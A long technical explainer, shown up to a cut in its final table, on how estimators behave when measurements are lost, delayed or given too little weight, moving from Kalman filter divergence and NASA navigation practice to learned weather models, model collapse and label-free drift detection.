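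In the classical theorem, a sensor measures the state perfectly and information is lost only in transmission. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, apply the idea to the sensor itself, which may be noisy, saturated or distorted. They proved that no estimator can keep the average squared error bounded unless the sensor's readings supply information about the growing components at a rate of at least the same sum of logarithms. Reaching that rate may not be enough, because the paper's guarantee of success requires additional information when the remaining uncertainty doesn't follow a bell curve.

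### When regular timing misses something

The timing of readings can matter as much as their number. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (Park and Sahai, 2011) discusses a state with two components. Both double at every step, and the second also changes sign. The sensor reads only their sum, so even-numbered readings depend on the first component's starting value plus the second's, and odd-numbered readings depend on the first minus the second. A filter that received only even-numbered readings would estimate the sum very well but could never estimate the two components separately. Similarly, a retailer that counts demand only on Mondays can't learn how demand varies over the week, however many Mondays it records.

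The filter therefore needs at least one even-numbered and one odd-numbered reading. If each reading goes missing with probability p, the chance of losing all the even-numbered readings over k steps is about pᵏᐟ², because there are only k/2 of them. The variance grows by a factor of 4ᵏ over the same steps, so the expected variance is finite only if 4√p is less than 1, which means p must be below 1/16. For a single state that doubles at each step, the variance grows just as fast, but p only has to be below 1/4. Needing both kinds of reading raises the required arrival rate from 75 to about 94 percent.

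Random timing removes the problem without a better sensor or more readings. Physical systems change continuously, so the second component passes through other phases between one regular sample and the next. In Park and Sahai's scheme, the sensor shifts each sample by a random amount, on a schedule the estimator also knows. Almost surely, no two readings then fall at the same point in the cycle, and any two together reveal both components. Park and Sahai proved that this brings the tolerable loss back to 1/α², or 1/4 in the example.

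### Late readings

Sinopoli and colleagues treat a significantly delayed reading as lost, because a controller needs the data in time to act on it. For estimation alone, late readings are still useful, because the estimator can go back to the moment of the measurement, insert the reading and rerun its predictions up to the present. Schenato (2008), in *Optimal estimation in networked control systems subject to random delay*, showed that whether the error stays bounded depends only on the share of readings that never arrive, not on how late the others are. If there is a maximum delay, the estimator needs only a limited memory.

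The bound can still be very large, because any error in an old reading has been growing since the measurement. Over ten steps, it grows by a factor of about 9 for a = 1.25 and 1,024 for a = 2. Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs*, find that the cost of controlling an unstable system also grows exponentially with the age of the last reading received.

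Once the user sets a limit on the error, a long enough delay has the same effect as a loss. In the example with a growth factor of 1.3 and a limit of 6.25, suppose that every reading arrives, but always late. With a delay of two steps, the variance settles at about 5.7, which is within the limit. With three steps, it settles at about 10.1, which is over the limit. In the longer 2013 version of their paper, Park and Sahai explain that a channel's capacity, the usual measure of how much information it can carry, doesn't account for delay. A noisy channel can therefore fail to stabilise a system that a noiseless channel of the same capacity would stabilise.

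### What the theorems assume

The calculations above assume a linear system and an estimator that uses its exact growth factors and noise levels. An estimator with the wrong model can fail even when every reading arrives. Real quantities also rarely grow forever. An epidemic, for example, runs out of people to infect. In practice, then, an "unbounded" error is one that grows until the estimate is useless.

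The theorems also assume that measurement errors average out to zero and that whether a reading goes missing doesn't depend on the state. Sinopoli and colleagues note that the second assumption can fail when sensors track a moving target, because readings are more likely to go missing as the target nears the edge of the area they cover. A retailer measuring demand through sales has the same problem, because products are more likely to sell out when demand is high. In such cases, even a high arrival rate gives little assurance that error stays bounded.

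A poor estimator needs more readings than a good one. Sinopoli and colleagues compared the full filter, which adjusts its gain after each miss, with a simpler one that keeps the gain fixed. In the 1.25 example, fixing the gain at a value tuned for uninterrupted readings raises the critical rate from 0.36 to about 0.45. The full filter is already the best possible estimator for this system, so no predictor, however accurate, can lower the rate below 0.36. That minimum depends on how unstable the world is.

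A long record of small errors is weak grounds for measuring less often, because those errors occurred while readings kept arriving at the old rate. To find out how many readings a predictor can do without, its operators need to know how fast its error grows when readings stop. They can test this by withholding readings from the predictor for various lengths of time while still recording them, as the Q-CTRL team did with satellite positions.

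## How can an estimator go wrong while measurements keep arriving?

A Kalman filter can receive every reading on time from a working instrument and still diverge, meaning that its true error grows far beyond the error it reports. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of how models of the atmosphere and oceans take in observations, says this often happens because the filter repeatedly underestimates its error. It then gives new readings too little weight, so they stop correcting the estimate.

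### A running average falls behind

Suppose the designer of a tracking filter believes the object is stationary and so sets the process noise to zero. The sensor's error variance is 1. The filter starts with no prior information about the position, so the first reading becomes the estimate, with a reported variance of 1. The second reading gets a gain of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and the variance falls to 1/2. The third gets a gain of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3. In general, the nth reading gets a gain of 1/n and leaves a variance of 1/n, so the estimate is the average of all the readings.

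If the object is stationary, no estimate based on those readings does better. But suppose it moves one unit per step, through positions 1, 2, 3, and so on. After n steps it is at n, but the average of its positions is (n + 1)/2, so the estimate is (n − 1)/2 units behind, apart from a little sensor noise. After 100 steps the lag is 49.5 units. The reported variance is 1/100, or a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true error is about 500 times the reported one. The next reading will be about 50 units above the estimate, but with a gain of 1/101 it will move the estimate by only half a unit, while the object has moved a whole unit.

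Anderson and Moore (1979), in a textbook on filtering, apply the same kind of filter to an object that moves in random steps instead of steadily, and find that the true error variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the steps have a variance of 1, the typical error after 100 readings is about 5.7 units, but the filter's own estimate of that error is still 0.1. They describe the old data as "saturating" the filter, which may then settle on a wrong value.

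A gain that stays above zero limits the damage. Suppose the gain is always K, and the estimate is L units behind after an update. The object moves one unit, the gap widens to L + 1, and the next reading closes a fraction K of it. The lag stops changing when L = (1 − K)(L + 1), which gives

L = (1 − K)/K

A designer can keep the gain above zero by admitting some process noise, because the reported variance then grows a little between readings. With a sensor variance of 1, the filter settles as follows:

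| Process noise | Settled gain | Lag | Scatter from sensor noise | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A filter with a wrong model does not necessarily diverge. *UltimateKalman* (2022), a paper on filtering software, simulates an object that moves 0.2 units per step, tracked by a filter that models the motion as random steps with a standard deviation of 1. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 10. The estimates track the object well because, according to the formulas, their lag settles at about 1.9 units, well within the filter's reported error, which settles at about 3.1.

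### When more process noise helps

*Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) demonstrates both "true" and "apparent" divergence in a one-number system. In true divergence, the error grows without limit while the reported error stays small. In apparent divergence, the error stays bounded but is much larger than the reported error. The running average is a case of true divergence. With a process noise of 0.011, the same filter shows apparent divergence, because its estimate stays 9 units behind while its reported error is 0.32.

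Fitzgerald also found that increasing the process noise may or may not cure divergence. *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter* (Price, 1968) helps to explain this with a formula for the true error of a filter whose dynamics and noise levels are both wrong. The error stays bounded if old errors die out and the modelling mistakes add a bounded amount of error at each step. In the running average, old errors don't die out fast enough, because the gain tends to zero. A constant gain fixes that, and since the object moves only one unit per step, the lag is bounded. But if the object also speeds up by one unit per step, the error added at each step has no bound. The lag then grows by (1 − K)/K with every reading, and a larger gain only slows its growth.

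*Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering* (Hagar, 1973) describes a filter that estimates how fast one spacecraft is approaching another in orbit. The filter uses Doppler radar measurements and assumes that the closing speed is constant. In Hagar's simplified equations of motion, the speed changes exponentially unless the approach is exactly horizontal. Without process noise, the filter's gain shrinks to zero and the estimate diverges. With a fixed amount of process noise, the gain settles above zero, but the estimate still diverges later.

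More data may not correct an estimator that uses a wrong model. *Kalman filtering and smoothing for linear wave equations with model error* (2011) studies a filter that assumes the wrong speed for a travelling wave. As observations accumulate, the estimate converges to a limit that depends on the error in the speed but not on any error in the assumed sensor noise.

Anderson and Moore explain that if a designer's only errors are to overstate the noise levels and the starting uncertainty, the true error variance never exceeds the reported one. This guarantee doesn't cover an error in the dynamics, such as a missing velocity. Guaranteeing a bound whatever is wrong with the model almost always requires a tracked system in which disturbances fade, and disturbances to a ship's position don't.

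### The Navy's experiments

Cantone and Chirkis applied a filter designed for stationary objects to a moving vehicle, using 20 readings taken one second apart. The readings rise from 0.11 to 2.15 feet, so the vehicle moves about a tenth of a foot per second. The four runs differ only in the process noise. The gains and lags below follow from the formulas above, assuming a sensor variance of 0.1, the value used in their first experiment.

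| Process noise | Settled gain | Settled lag | What Cantone and Chirkis observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.95 ft | a smooth estimate that drifts away from the truth |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.27 ft | a better fit, but still a poor one |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.06 ft | an estimate that mostly follows the readings |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 ft | an estimate that almost copies the readings |

In the first run, the lag is still growing when the readings end. The last estimate is 1.31 feet, with a reported error of 0.1, but the vehicle is at about 2 feet. The curve looks fine because a small gain makes an estimate smooth whether or not it is right. In the last run, the filter is close to the truth but adds almost nothing to the readings, and Cantone and Chirkis ask why anyone would then use a filter.

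The settled gain depends only on the ratio of the process noise to the sensor variance, so overstating the sensor variance tenfold has the same effect on the gain as understating the process noise tenfold. A designer can make a filter ignore its readings by assuming too much sensor noise. The assumed sensor variance here is 0.1, more than ten times the variance of the 20 readings around a straight line, which is about 0.009.

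### How a filter comes to reject good readings

A small gain weakens the effect of a reading, but many filters can also discard a reading entirely. Before each update, these filters run a reasonableness test, which statisticians call a chi-squared test. It divides the squared residual by the variance the filter predicts for that residual (P⁻ + R in the one-number case). If the result is above a limit, the filter ignores the reading. A limit of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations, so a filter with a correct model and bell-curve noise would reject only 0.27 percent of its readings.

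The test exists for good reasons. In one of Cantone and Chirkis's experiments, a failed sensor reports 10 feet for a stationary vehicle at 1 foot, and the test rejects the reading. In *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, NASA's current guidance, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) call such tests essential for the extended Kalman filter, which treats curved relationships as straight lines near the current estimate. A very large residual would take the filter outside the region where that approximation is fair.

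But the test compares each residual with the filter's own reported error, so a filter that reports too small an error rejects the readings that would correct it. In the running average example, with a limit of three standard deviations and no sensor noise, the estimate after six readings is 3.5 and the reported variance is 1/6. The filter predicts a residual with a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/6), or 1.08, so it accepts residuals up to 3.24. The seventh reading is 7, which gives a residual of 3.5. The filter rejects it and every later reading, since each is further away. The estimate stays at 3.5, with a reported error of 0.41, and after 100 steps it is 96.5 units behind, compared with 49.5 without the test.

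Some process noise widens the limit while the filter is rejecting readings, so the filter may accept them again if the object stops. The limit won't catch up with a steady drift, because it grows roughly as the square root of time while the gap grows in proportion to time. The filter needs enough process noise from the start to avoid this. Under a steady drift, the residual in standard deviations settles at the drift per step divided by the square root of the process noise. In the Navy's first run with a moving vehicle, that is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, so a three-standard-deviation test would eventually have made that filter stop accepting readings.

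Cantone and Chirkis give the example of a satellite. Uneven heating of the Earth's surface makes the atmosphere bulge outwards, which adds drag that the model leaves out. The satellite departs from its predicted path, the residuals grow, and the filter eventually rejects the measurements and continues predicting without correction.

A filter can also lock itself out when its model is right. In two further experiments, the vehicle really is stationary at 1 foot, and Cantone and Chirkis tighten the test:

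- With a limit of two standard deviations, the filter rejects three of ten noisy readings, all of them near 0.25 feet. The final estimate works out at about 1.11 feet, slightly better than the plain average of all ten, which is 0.85.
- With a limit of one standard deviation, the filter rejects six of ten readings from a different set. The first two happen to be low, at 0.60 and 0.20 feet, and afterwards only low readings pass. The final estimate works out at 0.45 feet, although all ten average 0.96. One of the rejected readings was exactly 1 foot.

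Cantone and Chirkis point out that even the successful test has a risk. If the vehicle had been manoeuvring, the three rejected readings might have been valid, and the filter would have missed the manoeuvre.

In all of these failures, the estimate is wrong even though the channel meets the three conditions of independence. The channel's readings must also carry enough weight to override the model's predictions.

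### Overconfidence from the readings themselves

A very accurate sensor can make a filter overconfident. Zanetti, DeMars and Bishop (2009), in *On Underweighting Nonlinear Measurements*, simulated a spacecraft that uses lidar, a laser instrument, to measure its distance and direction to another spacecraft. After about 1.3 hours the lidar loses its target for four minutes, and the position error grows. The filter treats distance as a straight-line function of position, although the true function is curved. When the position is uncertain and the lidar is accurate to about ten centimetres, the error from this approximation can be as important as the sensor's own error, but the filter leaves it out.

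In many of the 100 simulated runs, the first readings after the gap therefore cut the reported error much faster than the true error. The next reading differed from the prediction by more than five standard deviations, so the filter rejected it. In a few runs, the reported error grew enough during the rejections for the filter to accept readings again, but in many others the estimate diverged. Without the rejection test, the filter would have accepted every reading and still diverged.

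Zanetti and colleagues tested a remedy called underweighting, which deliberately lowers the gain when the filter is very uncertain. The Space Shuttle's version adds 20 percent of the prior variance to the predicted variance of the residual whenever the position uncertainty is above 1,000 metres. In the one-number case, a nearly perfect reading then reduces a reported error of 1,000 metres to about 408 metres, instead of almost to zero. The next readings still have a substantial gain, so they can correct errors from the first one. In the lidar simulation, the filter recovered after the gap when it used underweighting, and its reported error matched the spread of true errors across the 100 runs.

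Underweighting makes the filter improve more slowly when readings are good. Carpenter and D'Souza cite research showing that if underweighting stays on permanently, the filter never becomes as accurate as it could. The Shuttle therefore switched it off below 1,000 metres. They note that the Artemis I mission also used underweighting.

Jiang, Shi and Moura (2024) proved in *A new framework for nonlinear Kalman filters* that these filters tend to understate their error when the measurement is a curved function of the state. The proof assumes that the filter's approximations are right on average, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They also show that a more accurate sensor can make the estimate worse, because the reported error falls much faster than the true error. In their solution, the filter redoes its approximation at the new estimate after each update and recalculates how much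 the measurement helped. If the update made the estimate worse, the filter can undo it. In tests with little measurement noise, this cut the error by more than a factor of ten in several applications.

A filter can also go wrong when its readings share errors. Many instruments now smooth their data internally, often with a Kalman filter, so an error in one output carries over into the next. The receiving filter treats these errors as independent. If 100 readings all share the same error, with a variance of 1, their average is no more accurate than a single reading, but a filter tracking a stationary object would report a variance of 0.01. Carpenter and D'Souza warn that chaining filters like this promotes divergence, or at least a biased estimate, and that the strength of the correlation between errors is almost never available to the receiving filter.

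### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can manage an estimator's overconfidence well. Carpenter and D'Souza state that NASA has used extended Kalman filters on dozens of missions in the Gemini and Apollo era, well over a hundred Shuttle flights and many robotic missions, and that nobody has ever attributed a failure to one of these filters. But experts designed the filters, which went through extensive simulation before flight, and in many cases people on the ground could step in.

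The most effective remedy is to correct the model. If the stationary-object filter also estimated speed, its typical error after 100 readings would be about 0.2 units instead of 49.5. But this requires knowing what the model is missing and being able to estimate it from the readings. For unknown accelerations and sensor biases, Carpenter and D'Souza recommend adding quantities to the state and modelling them as varying over time. If the filter treats a bias as constant, its reported uncertainty about the bias shrinks towards zero and new readings barely change the estimate, as with the running average. When an uncertain quantity can't be determined from the readings, the filter can include its uncertainty in the calculation without estimating it. Leaving that uncertainty out produces what the guidance calls "filter smugness".

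Adding process noise is easier because it requires no diagnosis, but it lets more sensor noise into the estimate. For an object moving one unit per step, the best constant gain is about 0.75, which gives a typical error of 0.84. That is only 16 percent lower than the error from using each raw reading alone. Anderson and Moore list several alternatives, such as giving old readings less weight, discarding them after a fixed time, or setting a minimum gain. All of these keep the gain from vanishing but lose some of the benefit of old readings that were still good.

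The designer also has to decide how much process noise to add. Carpenter and D'Souza advise simulating the mission many times and adjusting the noise until the filter's estimate of its error matches the actual error. This works only if the simulation includes the disturbances the real mission will meet. They note that nobody knows the true state in flight, so engineers can only compare the filter's estimates with other estimates, such as later reconstructions that use more data.

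Residuals give an earlier warning. If the model is right, they should average zero, show no pattern over time, and vary as much as the filter predicts. Anderson and Moore call a mismatch the prime indicator of divergence. In the running average, every residual after the first few is positive, and by step 100 they are about 50 times their predicted size. A filter can use the mismatch to adjust its process noise. The filter in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Streamflow Models with Application to the Camastra Basin* (2026) does this, measuring the mismatch by averaging squared residuals divided by their predicted variance.

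Hagar points out that a single residual is not a meaningful sample, so monitoring takes time. It must also cover the rejected readings. In the Navy's strictest test, the four accepted readings were all within one standard deviation of the prediction, so checking only those would have revealed nothing wrong. A large residual doesn't show whether the model or the sensor is at fault. Small residuals can mislead too. If a sensor always reads five units too high, the estimate settles five units too high and the residuals average zero. Only a second instrument, or some other outside knowledge, would reveal that error.

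For this reason, Carpenter and D'Souza want operators to be able to override the reasonableness test. For each type of measurement, the operator can choose "accept", which applies the test, "inhibit", which blocks the readings, or "force", which uses them regardless of the result. Forcing readings from a broken sensor would corrupt the estimate, so the operator needs a reason independent of the filter to trust the sensor.

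A restart is the last option, and the guidance recommends preparing for one because any extended Kalman filter might diverge. If the reported error has become too small but the estimate is still good, operators can reset only the reported error. Otherwise they can return to a state saved before the problem began, or to a backup trajectory that the filter's updates have not changed. A full restart discards the information the filter has accumulated, and the first reading afterwards gets a gain of almost 1, so a faulty reading would badly distort the new estimate.

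A restart also doesn't change the model. If an operator resets the reported error of the locked-out running average after 100 steps, the next reading moves the estimate straight to 101. But the filter's model is still of a stationary object, so the filter rejects the seventh reading after the restart and every later one.

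## How do AI predictors fare without fresh ground truth?

An operator can reset a diverged filter's estimate, but the reset doesn't correct the filter's model of how the object moves. Similarly, a learned predictor applies a relation it learned from past data to current inputs, such as today's weather observations, and new inputs don't update that relation. A predictor can receive new inputs every few hours and still rely on a relation nobody has checked for years, because checking it requires recording new outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels.

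Weather forecasting is a good test of the navigation theory because a forecast doesn't change the weather. Tests on stored records have the same advantage, since a model can't affect data collected before it ran.

### Accuracy and age

To measure how a model ages, researchers train it on data up to a cutoff date and test it on later periods. A fall in accuracy is not enough to show ageing, because a later period may be harder to predict for any model. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which studies models built on hospital records, therefore compares each old model with a new one trained and tested on the same year's data. Its measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The ageing effect is

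(AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

averaged over all the years tested. If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.74, the old model has lost 0.06 of an advantage of 0.30 over guessing, or a fifth.

*Drift Happens* (2026) uses a "forgetting curve" instead, which averages accuracy over all training cutoffs at the same distance from the test period. This removes the effect of any single hard period, but it can make a sudden failure look gradual. Suppose the data cover 20 periods, and a single change after the tenth lowers the accuracy of every earlier model by 10 points. At a distance of one period, only one of the 19 pairs of cutoff and test period spans the change, so the average loss is 0.5 points. The loss rises to 3.3 points at a distance of five and the full 10 at a distance of ten, so the curve slopes down smoothly even though each model's accuracy fell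 all at once.

Following one model through time avoids this problem. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tested a classifier that predicts which questions on the Stack Exchange forums will attract high engagement. A version trained only once performed gradually worse over the weekly tests. A version retrained every quarter did consistently better, and its accuracy jumped after each retraining.

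Such decline is widespread. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) notes that it affects even large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and that retraining such models frequently is too expensive to be practical. The paper also tested methods for predicting a model's future parameters from its past versions, but none consistently beat using the latest version unchanged.

But some models lose little accuracy over time. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. They tested it on each half-year afterwards and found little or no drop in accuracy. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, and its accuracy fell clearly as they tested it on groups with more patients of other ages. Time since training is therefore only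 a rough guide to a model's error. A hospital could use the first model safely for years, then lose accuracy within a week of opening a ward for a different kind of patient.

### Forecasts that run on their own output

A learned weather model usually predicts one short step ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step, as in dead reckoning. The model may have trained mostly on real weather, but after the first step it works from its own output, including any errors.

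*A comparison of observing system experiments* (Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) compares AIFS, a learned model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used operationally since February 2025, with IFS, the centre's physics-based model. Both start from the same analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that IFS produces by combining observations with a short forecast. AIFS then advances in six-hour steps, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

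In the middle and upper troposphere, AIFS's errors were mostly 10 to 25 percent smaller than those of IFS. At day five, this was equivalent to about half a day of extra forecast range in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, a day in the Southern Hemisphere, and a day and a half in the tropics. A learned model can therefore predict better than a physics-based one when neither receives new observations during the forecast. In the stratosphere, AIFS was mostly worse than IFS, partly because its developers gave errors at those heights less weight in training.

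Small errors grow in both models, but a learned model's own output can also take it into conditions unlike anything in its training data, where its errors may be much larger. If this has a 1 percent chance of happening at each step and the forecast never recovers, about a third of forecasts will have failed after 40 steps. The average error across all forecasts would rise smoothly, even though each failure is sudden.

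*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) ran four learned weather models on their own output for 60 days, far beyond the range of useful daily forecasts. After 30 days, the researchers began inserting temperatures from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They compared the results with a run that received no data to see whether winds and other quantities also changed as they should. In a Kalman filter, the equations determine how much a measurement of one quantity corrects the others, but here the response depended on the model. Prithvi WxC and Aurora responded most strongly and GraphCast most weakly, and only three of the four reproduced the expected effect of temperature on the height of pressure levels. A measurement helps a model less if the model hasn't learned how the measured quantity relates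 to the others.

### What each observation is worth

Meteorologists have a direct way to find out what a measurement contributes. They withhold it, rerun the forecasts and see how much worse they get. Bormann and colleagues did this for both ECMWF models over three summer months and three winter months in 2022 and 2023. In separate runs, they withheld:

- all conventional observations, such as weather stations, balloons and aircraft
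- satellite measurements of microwave radiation
- satellite measurements of infrared radiation
- radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites

Both models got worse in every case. Losing the conventional observations did the most damage over the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, while losing the microwave data did the most over the Southern Hemisphere, which has fewer conventional observations. AIFS usually lost more accuracy than IFS, and in the tropics the percentage increase in its error could be twice as large, but it remained the more accurate of the two. ECMWF gives two possible reasons for AIFS's greater sensitivity. One is that a better model adds less error of its own, so errors in the starting conditions matter more. The other is that withholding observations changes the character of the analyses, which may then look less like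 the ones AIFS trained on.

ECMWF used its own operational analyses as the ground truth for scoring the forecasts. A short-range forecast may share errors with the analysis used to score it, so the comparison covers only forecasts of two days or more.

Losing part of a dense observing network can reduce a forecast's accuracy very little. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) randomly withheld weather stations from a learned model called ObsCast. With 30 percent of stations missing, errors were nearly indistinguishable from those with the full network. With half missing, they were modestly higher for forecasts of up to 18 hours. The other stations, satellites and instruments supplied much of the same information. But a random loss leaves some stations in every region, so this result doesn't show what would happen if one country stopped reporting.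 *FuXiWeather2* (2026) withheld whole satellite instruments from a learned system that estimates the current state of the atmosphere, and removing any of them generally increased the error.

An observation also becomes less useful as the forecast range grows. Global MetNet, the system in *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025), predicts rain over the next few hours. Its score is the number of correct rain predictions divided by the total number of correct rain predictions, misses and false alarms. Removing images from geostationary satellites lowered this score by about 0.03 to 0.05 for rain at the present moment, more than removing any other input did. At longer ranges, the loss was small.

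Withholding experiments are slow because each one repeats months of forecasts. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker method. GraphDOP is an ECMWF model that learned directly from observations, without a physics-based model. The method uses GraphDOP's derivatives to trace the forecast error back to the observations and estimate how much each one raised or lowered it. Microwave instruments contributed most. The derivatives also show which observations influence a particular forecast. For a 12-hour temperature forecast on Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, the most influential satellite readings were to the west, where the wind comes from. The method still needs a reference for the actual weather to calculate the forecast error.

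### Where the filter analogy fails

In all of these experiments, removing measurements generally increased the error, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a more accurate measurement improves the estimate if the filter's model is right, but this can fail for learned models. While testing an upgrade to IFS, ECMWF found that the new analyses were more accurate, yet AIFS forecasts started from them were significantly worse. AIFS had learned from analyses with the old characteristics, and its developers had to fine-tune it on the new ones before it could benefit.

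Nobody could have predicted this failure from drift measured before the upgrade, because it depended on a change in the software that supplied the inputs. A navigator can assume that uncertainty about position grows steadily with time since the last fix, but a learned model's error might stay stable for years and then far exceed the expected range overnight.

A learned model also has no formula that guarantees its reported error. When a reading goes missing, a Kalman filter's reported variance rises by an amount that follows from its assumptions. A learned forecaster has to learn this response in training, so the response needs to be tested. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tests it in a system that divides its uncertainty into a part due to the observations and a part due to the model. The researchers withhold one type of observation from 24 forecasts spread over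 a year, keeping all the random draws the same. The observation part should rise, and the model part should not change. If the model part also rises, the division is wrong. Passing this test shows only that the system responds to missing inputs. Its stated uncertainty could still be too small if the relation it learned is out of date.

Retraining also differs from a navigational fix. A navigator can correct a ship's position with one star sight because they already know how the sight relates to position. A developer who suspects that the relation a predictor learned has changed needs enough new outcomes to estimate it again, possibly for each kind of case.

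### Training on generated data

A developer who lacks fresh outcomes might train a new model on the old one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next generation on the first one's output, and so on. Later generations got worse, as rare kinds of text disappeared and mistakes built up. The decline was minor when each generation's training data also included a random tenth of the original text.

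A model that consists of one number helps explain both results. Suppose the model estimates an average from 100 data points with a variance of 1, so its first error has a variance of 1/100. If each later generation trains on 100 points drawn from the one before, it inherits the previous error and adds an independent one of the same size. The error follows a random walk, and its variance reaches 1 after 100 generations. If 10 of every 100 points are instead fresh real data, each generation keeps only nine tenths of the inherited error. This is the growth law with a = 0.9, so the variance levels off at about 5.3 times its starting value.

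| Training data for each generation | Typical error after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 points from the previous generation | 1.0 |
| 90 points from the previous generation and 10 new real ones | 0.23 |
| All earlier data plus 100 points from the previous generation | 0.13 |
| The original 100 real points only | 0.10 |
| The original 100 real points plus 10 new real ones per generation | 0.03 |

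In the third row, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the nth batch adds only 1/n of its sampling error. The added variances, as multiples of the first, are therefore 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum never exceeds about 1.64. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved such a bound for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) and found that keeping the earlier data also prevented collapse in language and image models.

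Collapse can therefore be avoided, but in this example the generated data never help, and the best result uses real data alone. The table also assumes that the true average stays the same. If it changes, only the rows with new real data contain information about the change, and even the last row's estimate would lag because the old points count as much as the new ones.

Generated data can help when they bring in knowledge from somewhere else. In *FuXiWeather2*, a model trained on real and simulated observations had smaller errors for almost all weather variables and heights than one trained only on real satellite observations. A checker that accepts or rejects each generated example can also supply outside knowledge. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that such checking can improve a model at first. Over many generations, though, the model converges on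 what the checker treats as correct, so the gains may reverse if the checker is wrong. A checker without recent measurements would pass outdated information on to the model.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

One kind of change can make a model less accurate in a way that cannot be detected from its inputs and outputs alone. Detecting it requires fresh outcomes, which are often slow or expensive to collect.

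Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a disease whenever a blood marker is present. Of every 100 patients, 50 have the disease, and 40 of these have the marker. No healthy patient has it. The model is therefore right about 90 patients and misses 10. Now imagine two worlds a year later:

- In the first, nothing has changed, and the model is still right about 90 patients in 100.
- In the second, a variant of the disease that leaves no marker has spread. There are still 40 patients with the marker, but 30 of the other 60 are now ill. The model is right about only 70.

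The inputs, the model's outputs and its stated confidence have the same distribution in both worlds, so any test that uses only these will raise an alarm equally often in both. If it gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time in the first world, it will detect the failure 5 percent of the time in the second. Neither more patients nor a more capable model with the same data would help. A doctor who had read about the variant might suspect the problem, but that knowledge comes from someone else's measurements.

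By contrast, confirmed diagnoses for 50 randomly chosen patients would nearly always distinguish the two worlds. The model would be right for about 45 of the patients in the first world and 35 in the second, give or take two or three.

Researchers call a change like this concept shift. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that adapting to it is impossible without new labels, because estimating how outcomes depend on inputs requires seeing both together. If the change is gradual and labels arrive after each step, a model can learn the pattern of the drift and predict the next step. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) shows that monitoring has the same limit. Without labels, a test can detect a change in the inputs, whether or not their relation to outcomes also changes, but it can't detect a change in that relation alone.

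Even when the inputs visibly change, we can't tell from them alone whether accuracy has risen or fallen. Suppose the marker now appears in 60 patients out of 100 instead of 40. If the disease has become more common but still produces the marker in 80 percent of cases, then 75 patients are ill. The model misses 15 of them, so its accuracy has fallen to 85 percent. But if more patients carry the marker and the risk for patients with and without it hasn't changed, then all 60 carriers are ill, along with a sixth of the other 40, and accuracy has risen to about 93 percent.

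Unless we know something special about a classifier, we can work out its accuracy on new, unlabeled data only if our assumptions about how the data changed determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It follows that no method of estimating accuracy without labels can work for every kind of change.

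Such methods can still be useful in practice. Garg and colleagues' method uses labelled data from the original setting to find a confidence threshold where the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is then the estimated accuracy on the new data. On a range of image and text tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the new-variant example, however, the model's confidence wouldn't change, so the estimate would be 90 percent in both worlds.

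### Disagreement as a warning

Another approach asks whether other plausible models would give the same answers. Many different models can fit the same training data. On familiar cases they should mostly agree, because the data constrained them there. If they disagree more on new cases, the training data may no longer be a good guide. Nguyen and colleagues built a monitor on this idea and called it D3M:

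1. **Train.** The developers train a classifier whose last layer is a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a fixed calculation. The average gives the prediction, and random draws from the distribution stand in for alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** They take a random batch of familiar cases without labels. For each set of random draws, they calculate how often its answers differ from the model's predictions, and keep the highest rate. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
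3. **Deploy.** For each batch of new cases, the monitor calculates the same highest rate. It raises an alarm if the rate is above, for example, 90 percent of the normal values.

The monitor needs no labels after training. It also doesn't need the training data, which matters to hospitals that can't keep patient records on every device. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three kinds of data on which they knew accuracy had fallen, and kept the false alarm rate on familiar data below 10 percent. The table shows the share of failures the monitor detected, by the number of new cases in a batch.

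| Change in the data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
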